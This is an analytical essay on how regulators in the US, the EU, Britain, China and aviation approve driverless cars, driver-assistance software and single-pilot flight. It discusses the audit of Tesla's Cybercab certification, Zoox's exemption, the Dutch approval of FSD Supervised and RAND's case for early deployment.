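American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla needed no permission from NHTSA to deploy the Cybercab, as long as the car met all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Some standards set a level of performance, such as a maximum stopping distance, and others require particular equipment. The standards were written on the assumption that every car would have a driver. The brake standard, No. 135, has applied since 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

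No federal standard tests how well a computer drives, but the rules require a pedal even in a car whose passengers should never press it. Waymo's cars and the Model Y taxis that Tesla runs in parts of Texas and Florida meet this requirement because they are adapted from ordinary cars and keep the controls. A Cybercab could run the same software as a Model Y and still break the rules because it lacks the pedal.

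On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to require a brake pedal only in cars that people can drive. In other cars, onboard equipment would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely on commands sent from outside the vehicle. Every car would still have to stop within the same distance. The measurement starts when force reaches the pedal or, in a driverless car, when the computer sends the braking command. NHTSA considers the two equivalent, which is fair as a test of brakes. But the test leaves out the time the software takes to recognise an obstacle, and at 100 kilometres per hour a car covers almost 28 metres every second.

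On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency is separately developing performance requirements for automated driving, according to Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first requirements by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If the pedal rule takes effect well before then, driverless cars will for a time have fewer equipment rules to meet and still no federal requirements for how well they drive.

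### Tesla's reading of the rules

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars. It will examine the technical data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that he sees no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. He seems to have a better argument than Tesla, at least about the brakes. Tesla could argue that a rule about the driver's brake pedal doesn't apply to a car without a driver, and the word "applicable" leaves some room for that, but NHTSA's June proposal would hardly be necessary if the pedal requirement already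 excluded such cars.

The dispute matters mostly because an exemption allows a company to deploy only up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet the standards. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the Cybercab would not be subject to that limit. The 1,000 cars in the audit would be within the limit, but production would exceed it if it grew as rapidly as Elon Musk has promised.

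If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla can't fix the problem with an over-the-air update, because the car would need physical parts such as a pedal. The company could go to court or apply for an exemption late. A late application may become easier, since NHTSA is planning a rule that would let its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the agency granted it. The rule would help companies with unsold prototypes but weaken the incentive to apply before building.

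### Zoox and the cap of 2,500

Zoox, which Amazon owns, tried self-certification first. Its vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no driving controls. NHTSA began investigating the certification in 2022. The investigation ended in 2025, when Zoox accepted an exemption for demonstration rides and had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards, according to Just Auto. NHTSA also barred it from charging for rides in those vehicles.

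Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge fares. It applied on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations. NHTSA (2026) invited public comments until 10 April and granted the application on 29 July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, window glass and the protection of occupants in a crash. NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the waived requirements.

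| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Tesla's own certification |
| NHTSA's review | Before paid rides | After commercial service began |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 in each of two years | None, if the certification is valid |
| Sale to the public | Forbidden | Allowed, if the certification is valid |
| Extra conditions | Added reports, published maps, remote operators in the US | None from an exemption |

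The extra reports cover crashes and vehicles that stop where they shouldn't. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures, and it can withdraw the exemption. In The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, Morrison is confident about the equipment but says the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately". The exemption is therefore weak evidence that Zoox's software drives well, but it limits how many vehicles are on the road while NHTSA evaluates the software.

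A cap of 2,500 vehicles also limits how quickly a company can gather evidence of safety. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than American drivers. If each taxi drives 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 taxis would take about 2.2 years to cover that distance. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it recalled all of them in July because they might not detect heavy smoke. A fleet of that size would need about 52 years.

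### What the record of Tesla's taxis can show

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Ys with an employee on board to monitor the car and intervene. In January 2026 it started removing these monitors from some cars. A crash rate for driverless operation would have to exclude every mile driven with a monitor, who may have prevented crashes.

| Figure | Does it give a driverless crash rate? |
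|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes and driverless miles, by city | Yes |
| About 1,000 Cybercabs in NHTSA's audit | No, because it doesn't give the number in service or their mileage |
| Four Cybercab crashes in September 2026 | No, because a person was supervising each car and the mileage is missing |
| Four reports of speeding in school zones | No, because nobody has counted the trips on which the cars kept to the limit |

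The September crashes give little information about safety because the crash rate depends on how many Cybercabs were in use. As a rough calculation, if each one in use drove 100 miles a day that month, all 1,000 would have covered 3 million miles and had 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 100 were in use, the rate would have been 13 per million.

NHTSA confirmed on 9 October that it was reviewing the petition about school zones, which covers Tesla's 2026 Model Y and Cybercab taxis. According to AutoSpies, the petition relies on one complaint to the agency, three reports from social media and links to three videos. Speeding depends on how the software sets the car's speed, so a car that ignores a school-zone limit once will probably do it again at the same place. Tesla could dismiss four reports as anecdotes if NHTSA needed a crash rate, but the agency can check for repeated speeding with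 a few test drives.

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system

In the European Union, a vehicle authority has to approve a car or a major system before customers can use it, and the approval normally holds in every member state. In April 2026 the Dutch authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, because the system uses an exemption for new technology that the rest of the EU has not yet accepted.

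RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, lasting over 3,000 hours, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with the system on. RDW compared these data with the record of recent Teslas without the system, and its own statisticians reviewed Tesla's analysis. Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly.

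This is far more scrutiny than any US agency gave the system before customers had it. But at the rate Tesla gives for average American drivers, people would have fewer than two major collisions in 1.8 million kilometres, so even a perfect record over that distance could not show that the system prevents them. RDW could learn more from frequent events such as late braking or missed signals, but it has not published those results because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

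By June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents". RDW, the regulator, doesn't define that phrase, but if it means major collisions, the record would be excellent. Average American drivers would have had about 23 over the same distance, and there would have been two or three at the rate Tesla claims for its system in North America, though Dutch roads are safer than American ones. RDW has also become more careful in its claims. It called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems when it announced the approval, and "at least as safe" in June.

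The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argues in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports even the modest claim that the system contributes positively to safety. It also asks why Europe should adopt software that NHTSA is investigating for running red lights and failing to warn drivers. RDW replies that the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla can't use its American safety statistics to support the European version.

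### From one approval to an EU vote

Other member states can accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* explains. By 3 November 2026, nine had accepted it, including Belgium and Slovenia. Finland followed a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026), and Italy was preparing to do the same. Permission in eleven countries therefore rests mainly on one country's assessment. If RDW missed a problem, most of the other countries would have had little chance of finding it.

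Officials elsewhere found one problem, a "speed offset" that let the driver set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. RDW had approved this, but Sweden's transport administration said the EU should not approve the system until Tesla removed its ability to speed, and France raised similar concerns. Germany then negotiated a limit of 10%, which RDW approved on 3 November. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the change lowers the maximum on a French motorway with a limit of 130 kilometres per hour from 195 to 143. A car needs 2.25 times as far to brake from 195 as from 130, and 1.21 times as far from 143.

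Germany also objected to the name Full Self-Driving, so Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Nordic officials had asked about winter driving too. According to correspondence obtained by Reuters and reported in Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, a Finnish official asked in an email whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres per hour, while a Danish official was impressed by how the system handled rush hour in Copenhagen.

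EU-wide approval needs votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France says it won't authorise the system as it stands, but with about 15% of the population it can't block approval alone. Meetings in June and October passed without a vote. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that the draft agenda for 15 December lists the request "with possible vote". It also reports that if the EU rejected the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and national approvals based on it would end too. In early December the European Commission confirmed that Tesla still had to make safety-related changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

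The vote would also affect other carmakers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a yes vote would oblige the Commission to propose changes to UN Regulation 171, the international rule on driver assistance. The committee meets in private, so outside groups can't formally question the evidence before the committee in effect sets policy for the whole industry. ETSC is right to object to this, because any good reasons a company has for keeping its software secret don't apply to the results of a public authority's safety tests.

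### UN, British and Chinese rules

UN vehicle regulations let one country's approval count in many others. Regulation 157 has covered Level 3 driving on motorways since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the main forum for a vote planned for June. On that schedule, it would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that choose to apply it. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case suits learned control better than a fixed list of tests would.

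Britain has put its standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services from spring 2026. The British test is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. If careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 60% of the crashes, for example, their crash rate is

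0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67

times the average. A car that crashed 20% less often than average would fail. Without mileage figures for careful drivers, British officials will have to estimate the standard before they can apply it.

China became stricter after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The car's driver-assistance system had been steering shortly before the crash. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving and to stop using customers to test unfinished software. In September 2025 it published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, planned to apply from 2027. That December it approved the first two Level 3 models, for use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

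### Finding defects before or after sale

The best argument for approval before sale is that an examiner can spot some defects in the design without waiting for a crash. An examiner can object to a 50% speed margin, and could have objected to Ford's cruise control ignoring stationary cars at speeds where the company allowed hands-free driving. But the examiner has to question the right assumption. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, before any airline flew it, the agency accepted Boeing's mistaken view of how pilots would respond to MCAS.

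Testing in advance is much less likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose a car mishandles a certain kind of junction once in 10,000 approaches. In 1,000 test approaches, the chance of seeing the failure even once is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%.

If 40,000 customers each drive through such a junction once a day, the failure happens about four times a day. The company can find it within a week if it records what went wrong, but people at those junctions are at risk until then.

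Waiting has a cost too, if the system turns out to be good. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars had about

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 840

fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A rule that kept its cars off the road until they had proved themselves would have lost much of that benefit, and most of the evidence for it. But regulators could not have known this beforehand, and the same freedom let Tesla put FSD into millions of cars before anyone outside the company had tested how it warns drivers in glare.

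Zoox's exemption is a sensible compromise. NHTSA examined the vehicle first, limited the number of vehicles, and can allow more driving as the reports come in. The main weakness is that no company has to seek an exemption if self-certification works for Tesla.

Software updates are harder to fit into any such scheme. According to TechCentral.ie, European authorities test each update before it ships and can refuse it. That might have stopped the release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses, but it would probably also have delayed the correction. Regulators could let urgent fixes through at once and examine only new features, but the school-bus error came from a change in how the cars predicted traffic, which a company could easily have described as an improvement rather than a new feature.

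## Why computer control spreads without a central decision

Computer control spreads through separate choices, as companies launch taxi services, drivers pay for subscriptions, utilities install relays and legislatures require automatic brakes. NHTSA can cap the number of Zoox taxis, and EU governments can vote on Tesla's driver assistance, but nobody decides how much of the world's traffic, flying or electricity computers should control. Computer control will therefore probably keep growing whether or not anyone creates a worldwide authority or control system.

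This claim is about the total use of computer control. Particular uses can still fail, and growth may or may not make people safer. A long decline in the total, without a global agreement to cause it, would disprove the claim.

A small calculation shows why separate decisions favour growth. Suppose that 20 cities each consider driverless taxis and that each is 90% likely to refuse. The chance that all of them refuse is

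0.9^20 ≈ 12%,

so there is an 88% chance that at least one city admits the taxis, even though any given city will probably turn them away. The calculation assumes that the cities decide independently. A crash that frightened all 20 at once could lead them all to refuse, much as ice can disable two sensors together.

### How fast two uses have grown

Waymo's cars passed one million miles without a driver in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. By the end of June 2026 Waymo counted 271.3 million. A running total can only rise, so the monthly pace is more informative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, which works out at roughly 2 million a month in 2023 and 2024. Since then the average has been

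(271.3 − 50) ÷ 18 ≈ 12.3 million miles a month.

The two counts may not cover exactly the same roads, but that could hardly explain a sixfold increase. Even so, 12.3 million miles a month is only about one in every 22,000 miles Americans drive.

Tesla's growth is in supervised driving. The figures in this table come from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and its shareholder letter from the following quarter.

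| Quarter | Active FSD customers (millions) | Teslas delivered to date (millions) | Customers per 100 cars delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The last column shows that the number of customers has grown faster than the number of Teslas. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) gives 1.74 million customers for the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. Tesla counts both outright buyers of the software and monthly subscribers, so the figure doesn't measure how often they use it.

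### Speed and wages

Some jobs were never practical for a person to do. No operator can rebalance a grid in the few seconds after it loses a large power station, so the choice is between automatic control and more blackouts. One automatic system can also create a need for another. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended automating the shunt reactors because power plants had disconnected faster than people could respond.

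People react fast enough to drive taxis, so companies probably automate them to save wages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a taxi works 16 hours a day for 350 days a year and that a driver costs $25 an hour. The driver's wages come to $140,000 a year. If remote assistance and extra cleaning cost $40,000 a year, a company that spends $100,000 on sensors and computers recovers the money in one year. A family that drives its own car would save no wages by buying the same equipment. This helps explain why driverless cars reached the public as taxis first.

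Airlines have a similar motive. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* lists crew costs and a pilot shortage among the arguments for single-pilot airliners, and reports that Airbus and Dassault asked the European regulator, EASA, to review the idea in 2017. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Under the manufacturers' first proposal, one of two pilots would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone.

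But the savings from flying with fewer pilots may be smaller than they look. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, expect little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign of such a change. The industry would also have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

### Revenue, pay and rivalry

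Tesla now sells its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software only by subscription, at $99 a month. The revenue gives Tesla a large incentive to put the software in as many cars as possible. Teslarati estimates this revenue at about $2 billion a year by multiplying the price by 1.7 million customers, but that is too high because it counts customers who paid in advance and owe no monthly fee.

Elon Musk has a personal reason as well. His 2025 pay award includes a milestone of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla added a record 260,000 customers in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would need

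(10 − 1.74) ÷ (4 × 0.26) ≈ 8 years

to reach the milestone, which is within the award's ten-year window. Tesla says that three in four North American buyers already take the software, so Teslarati reasons that most further growth has to come from places that have yet to approve it, such as China and much of Europe. The milestone counts customers, regardless of how often they crash. That doesn't prove that the award has influenced any safety decision, but it is a good reason for regulators to want independent evidence.

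Competition adds pressure to adopt computer control. In 2020, more than 40 companies were competing to put automated cars on the road (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). A company that waits for better evidence may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Governments compete too. Many American cities wanted to host tests, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). That year, Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so a company that met the state's rules didn't need each city's approval.

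### When the law requires automatic brakes

Some computer control spreads because legislatures require it. Congress made railways install positive train control even though its estimated costs far exceeded its safety benefits. Automatic emergency braking spread voluntarily at first. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their American cars, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95%, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Because nearly all of these carmakers' cars already had the system, the main purpose of the binding American standard that followed in May 2024 was to make the brakes work better.

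The standard requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The car must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, even if it cannot avoid the collision. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop from 62 miles per hour, so the computer has to start braking about two seconds before it would reach a stationary car. At that point, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. This is why carmakers fear that cars built to the standard will brake erratically, and why their association has sued to block it.

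NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is less than $1 million for each life saved, even without counting the prevented injuries. But on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although Land Line reported the extension as settled.

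NHTSA worries that carmakers would be unable to certify some models in time and so could not sell them. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) also reports that 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The tests are limited evidence for a delay, because cars built four years before a deadline would not normally meet it. NHTSA estimates that two more years would lead to roughly 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their brakes anyway.

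Heavy lorries are further behind. Congress asked for automatic braking on them in 2021, and five years later there is no final rule. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, published by an association of truckers, welcomes the delay, citing needless braking by these systems. It also reports that NHTSA had completed only 38 of the 57 rules Congress ordered in three transport laws since 2012. American mandates are therefore an unreliable way to spread computer control.

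The European Union has moved faster, requiring all new cars to brake automatically for other vehicles since July 2024 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The European Commission expected its whole package of vehicle safety measures, which includes automatic braking, to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038.

### Small steps and lost skill

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit could hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines removed the last three over several decades as equipment took over their work, and nobody had to approve the two-person cockpit at the outset. Car owners accept smaller steps, some of them after buying the car. Tesla, for example, planned an update to version 15 that would let a driver point at a spot on the display and have the car drive there. Few owners would see this convenient way to choose a parking space as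 a decision about who drives.

People tend to compare each step with the one before. If each of ten software updates raised a car's crash rate by 3%, the company might not notice any of them in its data, but together they would raise the rate by

1.03^10 − 1 ≈ 34%.

Small improvements accumulate in the same way, so companies should compare the latest version with a much earlier one as well as with the one just before it.

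Going back to manual control is easiest while people still do the job. After its 2009 collision, the Washington Metro returned to manual driving for fifteen years, which was possible because every train still had a driver. Bainbridge had warned that manual skill fades without practice, and in 2013 the FAA advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often after it found an increase in handling errors. Equipment can also make going back harder, since a Cybercab has no steering wheel. A city that banned driverless taxis after most of its taxi drivers had found other work would need time to replace them. Most places are far from that situation, because the great majority of adults who drive still do so by hand.

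### RAND's case for starting early

None of these causes depends on computer control being safer than human control. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, argues that driverless cars could save more lives if governments allowed them before they were nearly perfect. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Courthouse News quotes Kalra's conclusion that it is sensible to allow cars that are "just moderately safer" than people.

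The underlying arithmetic is simple. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

annual road deaths × share of miles driven by computers × reduction in the death rate.

With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of the miles save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of the miles save 26,640. Almost all the benefit comes late, so an early start matters mainly because it brings the later stage forward. RAND illustrates this with two possible futures:

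| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Computers drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap of 520,000 lives depends heavily on the assumption that the software improves faster when many people use the cars. In the early future, this makes the cars 90% safer by 2035, five years before anyone can use them in the late future. If developers could learn as quickly from test fleets and simulation, they could launch nearly perfect cars in 2035 and the gap would shrink. Waymo's record gives some reason to think they can, since the company improved its software for years with trained drivers on board and then with a fairly small fleet.

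Kalra and Groves ran 500 futures with different assumptions about adoption, safety and traffic growth. They found that the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. All 500 futures use the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model calculates the consequences of whatever the user assumes. It does not predict how fast cars will spread or improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

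The 10% threshold is also hard to apply. RAND has estimated that it takes about 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate. By that estimate, a 10% improvement would take about 20 billion, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance. Waymo would need well over a century to drive that far at its recent pace. Injuries are much more common, so an improvement in the injury rate can be demonstrated sooner. Waymo is far past the threshold for injuries on city streets, and RAND's argument supports letting it continue there. The argument is much weaker for Tesla's FSD, because nobody outside the company can estimate how safe it is without a supervising driver.

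RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the work. The report also went through peer review. Readers can check its conclusion by changing the assumptions, which is a better safeguard than peer review or RAND's statement.

### Public trust and who bears the risk

Kalra herself raises an important objection. A backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, she says, and cause the greatest loss of life of all, so the right moment to start is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Suppose that a backlash would cut the lives saved by an early start from 1.1 million to 200,000, and that a late start carries no such risk. The early start would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded

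(1,100,000 − 580,000) ÷ (1,100,000 − 200,000) ≈ 58%.

The 2023 Cruise crash contributed to the end of Cruise's taxi service, but Waymo's mileage grew faster afterwards. This suggests that a serious crash need not stop the spread of driverless taxis, but one case can't show how the public would respond to a string of deaths.

A fall in total deaths can also hide a change in who dies. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, and driverless cars would prevent 50 of those deaths but cause 40 new ones. Ten fewer people would die, but 40 people who would otherwise have lived would be killed. Some of them might be pedestrians who never chose to ride in such a car, but who bear part of the risk while the company collects the fares. This is a reason to make companies pay for the harm they cause and to publish results for pedestrians separately.

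Bystanders' lack of consent is a weaker reason to prefer human drivers, because human drivers also kill people who never agreed to the risk. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from its benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. So far, people outside its cars seem to have benefited too.

### Uses that have stalled

More than 40 companies may have tried to develop automated cars, but many have stopped. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it gave up robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Competition can therefore end a project as well as speed it up. But GM moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for its own cars, and in 2025 it announced a system for 2028 that would let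 drivers look away from the road.

Governments have refused driverless cars as well. India's transport minister said in 2017, and again in 2023, that he would not allow them because they would take drivers' jobs. Local opposition has been less effective where a state holds the power. In August 2023 California's regulators let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. When the state banned Waymo from driving on motorways in November 2026, the company suspended motorway rides everywhere, so a decision in one place can affect service in others.

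Airliners with one pilot are the best-documented case of restraint in adopting computer control. Rutten and colleagues drew on simulator trials to study flights on which one pilot would leave the controls for up to 150 minutes. In one scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Pilots can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure barred the returning pilot from all decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey during a failure.

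The lone pilot could also fall ill. One simulation suggested that a fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and the researchers found no equipment that could detect illness as reliably, especially when the signs are subtle. They also considered lavatory breaks, because a pilot who has to leave the controls while the other is still half asleep is in effect incapacitated. They concluded that nobody can currently show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at work.

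That is weaker than showing that they would be dangerous. The trials were small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. EASA accepted the conclusion for today's cockpits and decided to develop new automation in aircraft that keep both pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot remains available while the evidence accumulates. EASA has therefore refused to allow the removal of a pilot while encouraging the technology that might one day justify it. In September 2026, the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

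Regulators can also withdraw a permission that has lasted for decades. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna business jets, a decision that affects about 1,250 aircraft. This shows that a use can shrink even while cockpits in general become more automated, although the decision was not a ruling on automation.

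### What international rules could change

International rules would have the most influence where a few companies make the equipment and it crosses borders. An airline could hardly use a one-pilot airliner on long routes if the destination countries refused to let it land, so a common rule could keep such aircraft out of most international service. A treaty would have much less influence on relays and metro trains, because they stay in one country and hundreds of separate operators buy them.

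Such rules can also speed the spread of computer control. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approvals and to accelerate the use of automated flight decks, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). A manufacturer that must meet one set of requirements instead of two can sell its equipment sooner and in more places. Strict shared requirements help good designs spread, but a mistake in the requirements would spread just as widely.

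The most useful rule for cars would require companies in every country to report crashes, miles driven and software versions. A company can now give evidence to one country's regulator and withhold it from the public in another. With shared data, a city could judge a driverless car service by its record elsewhere before admitting it. Driverless cars would still spread, but companies that launch first and disclose little would have less of an advantage.
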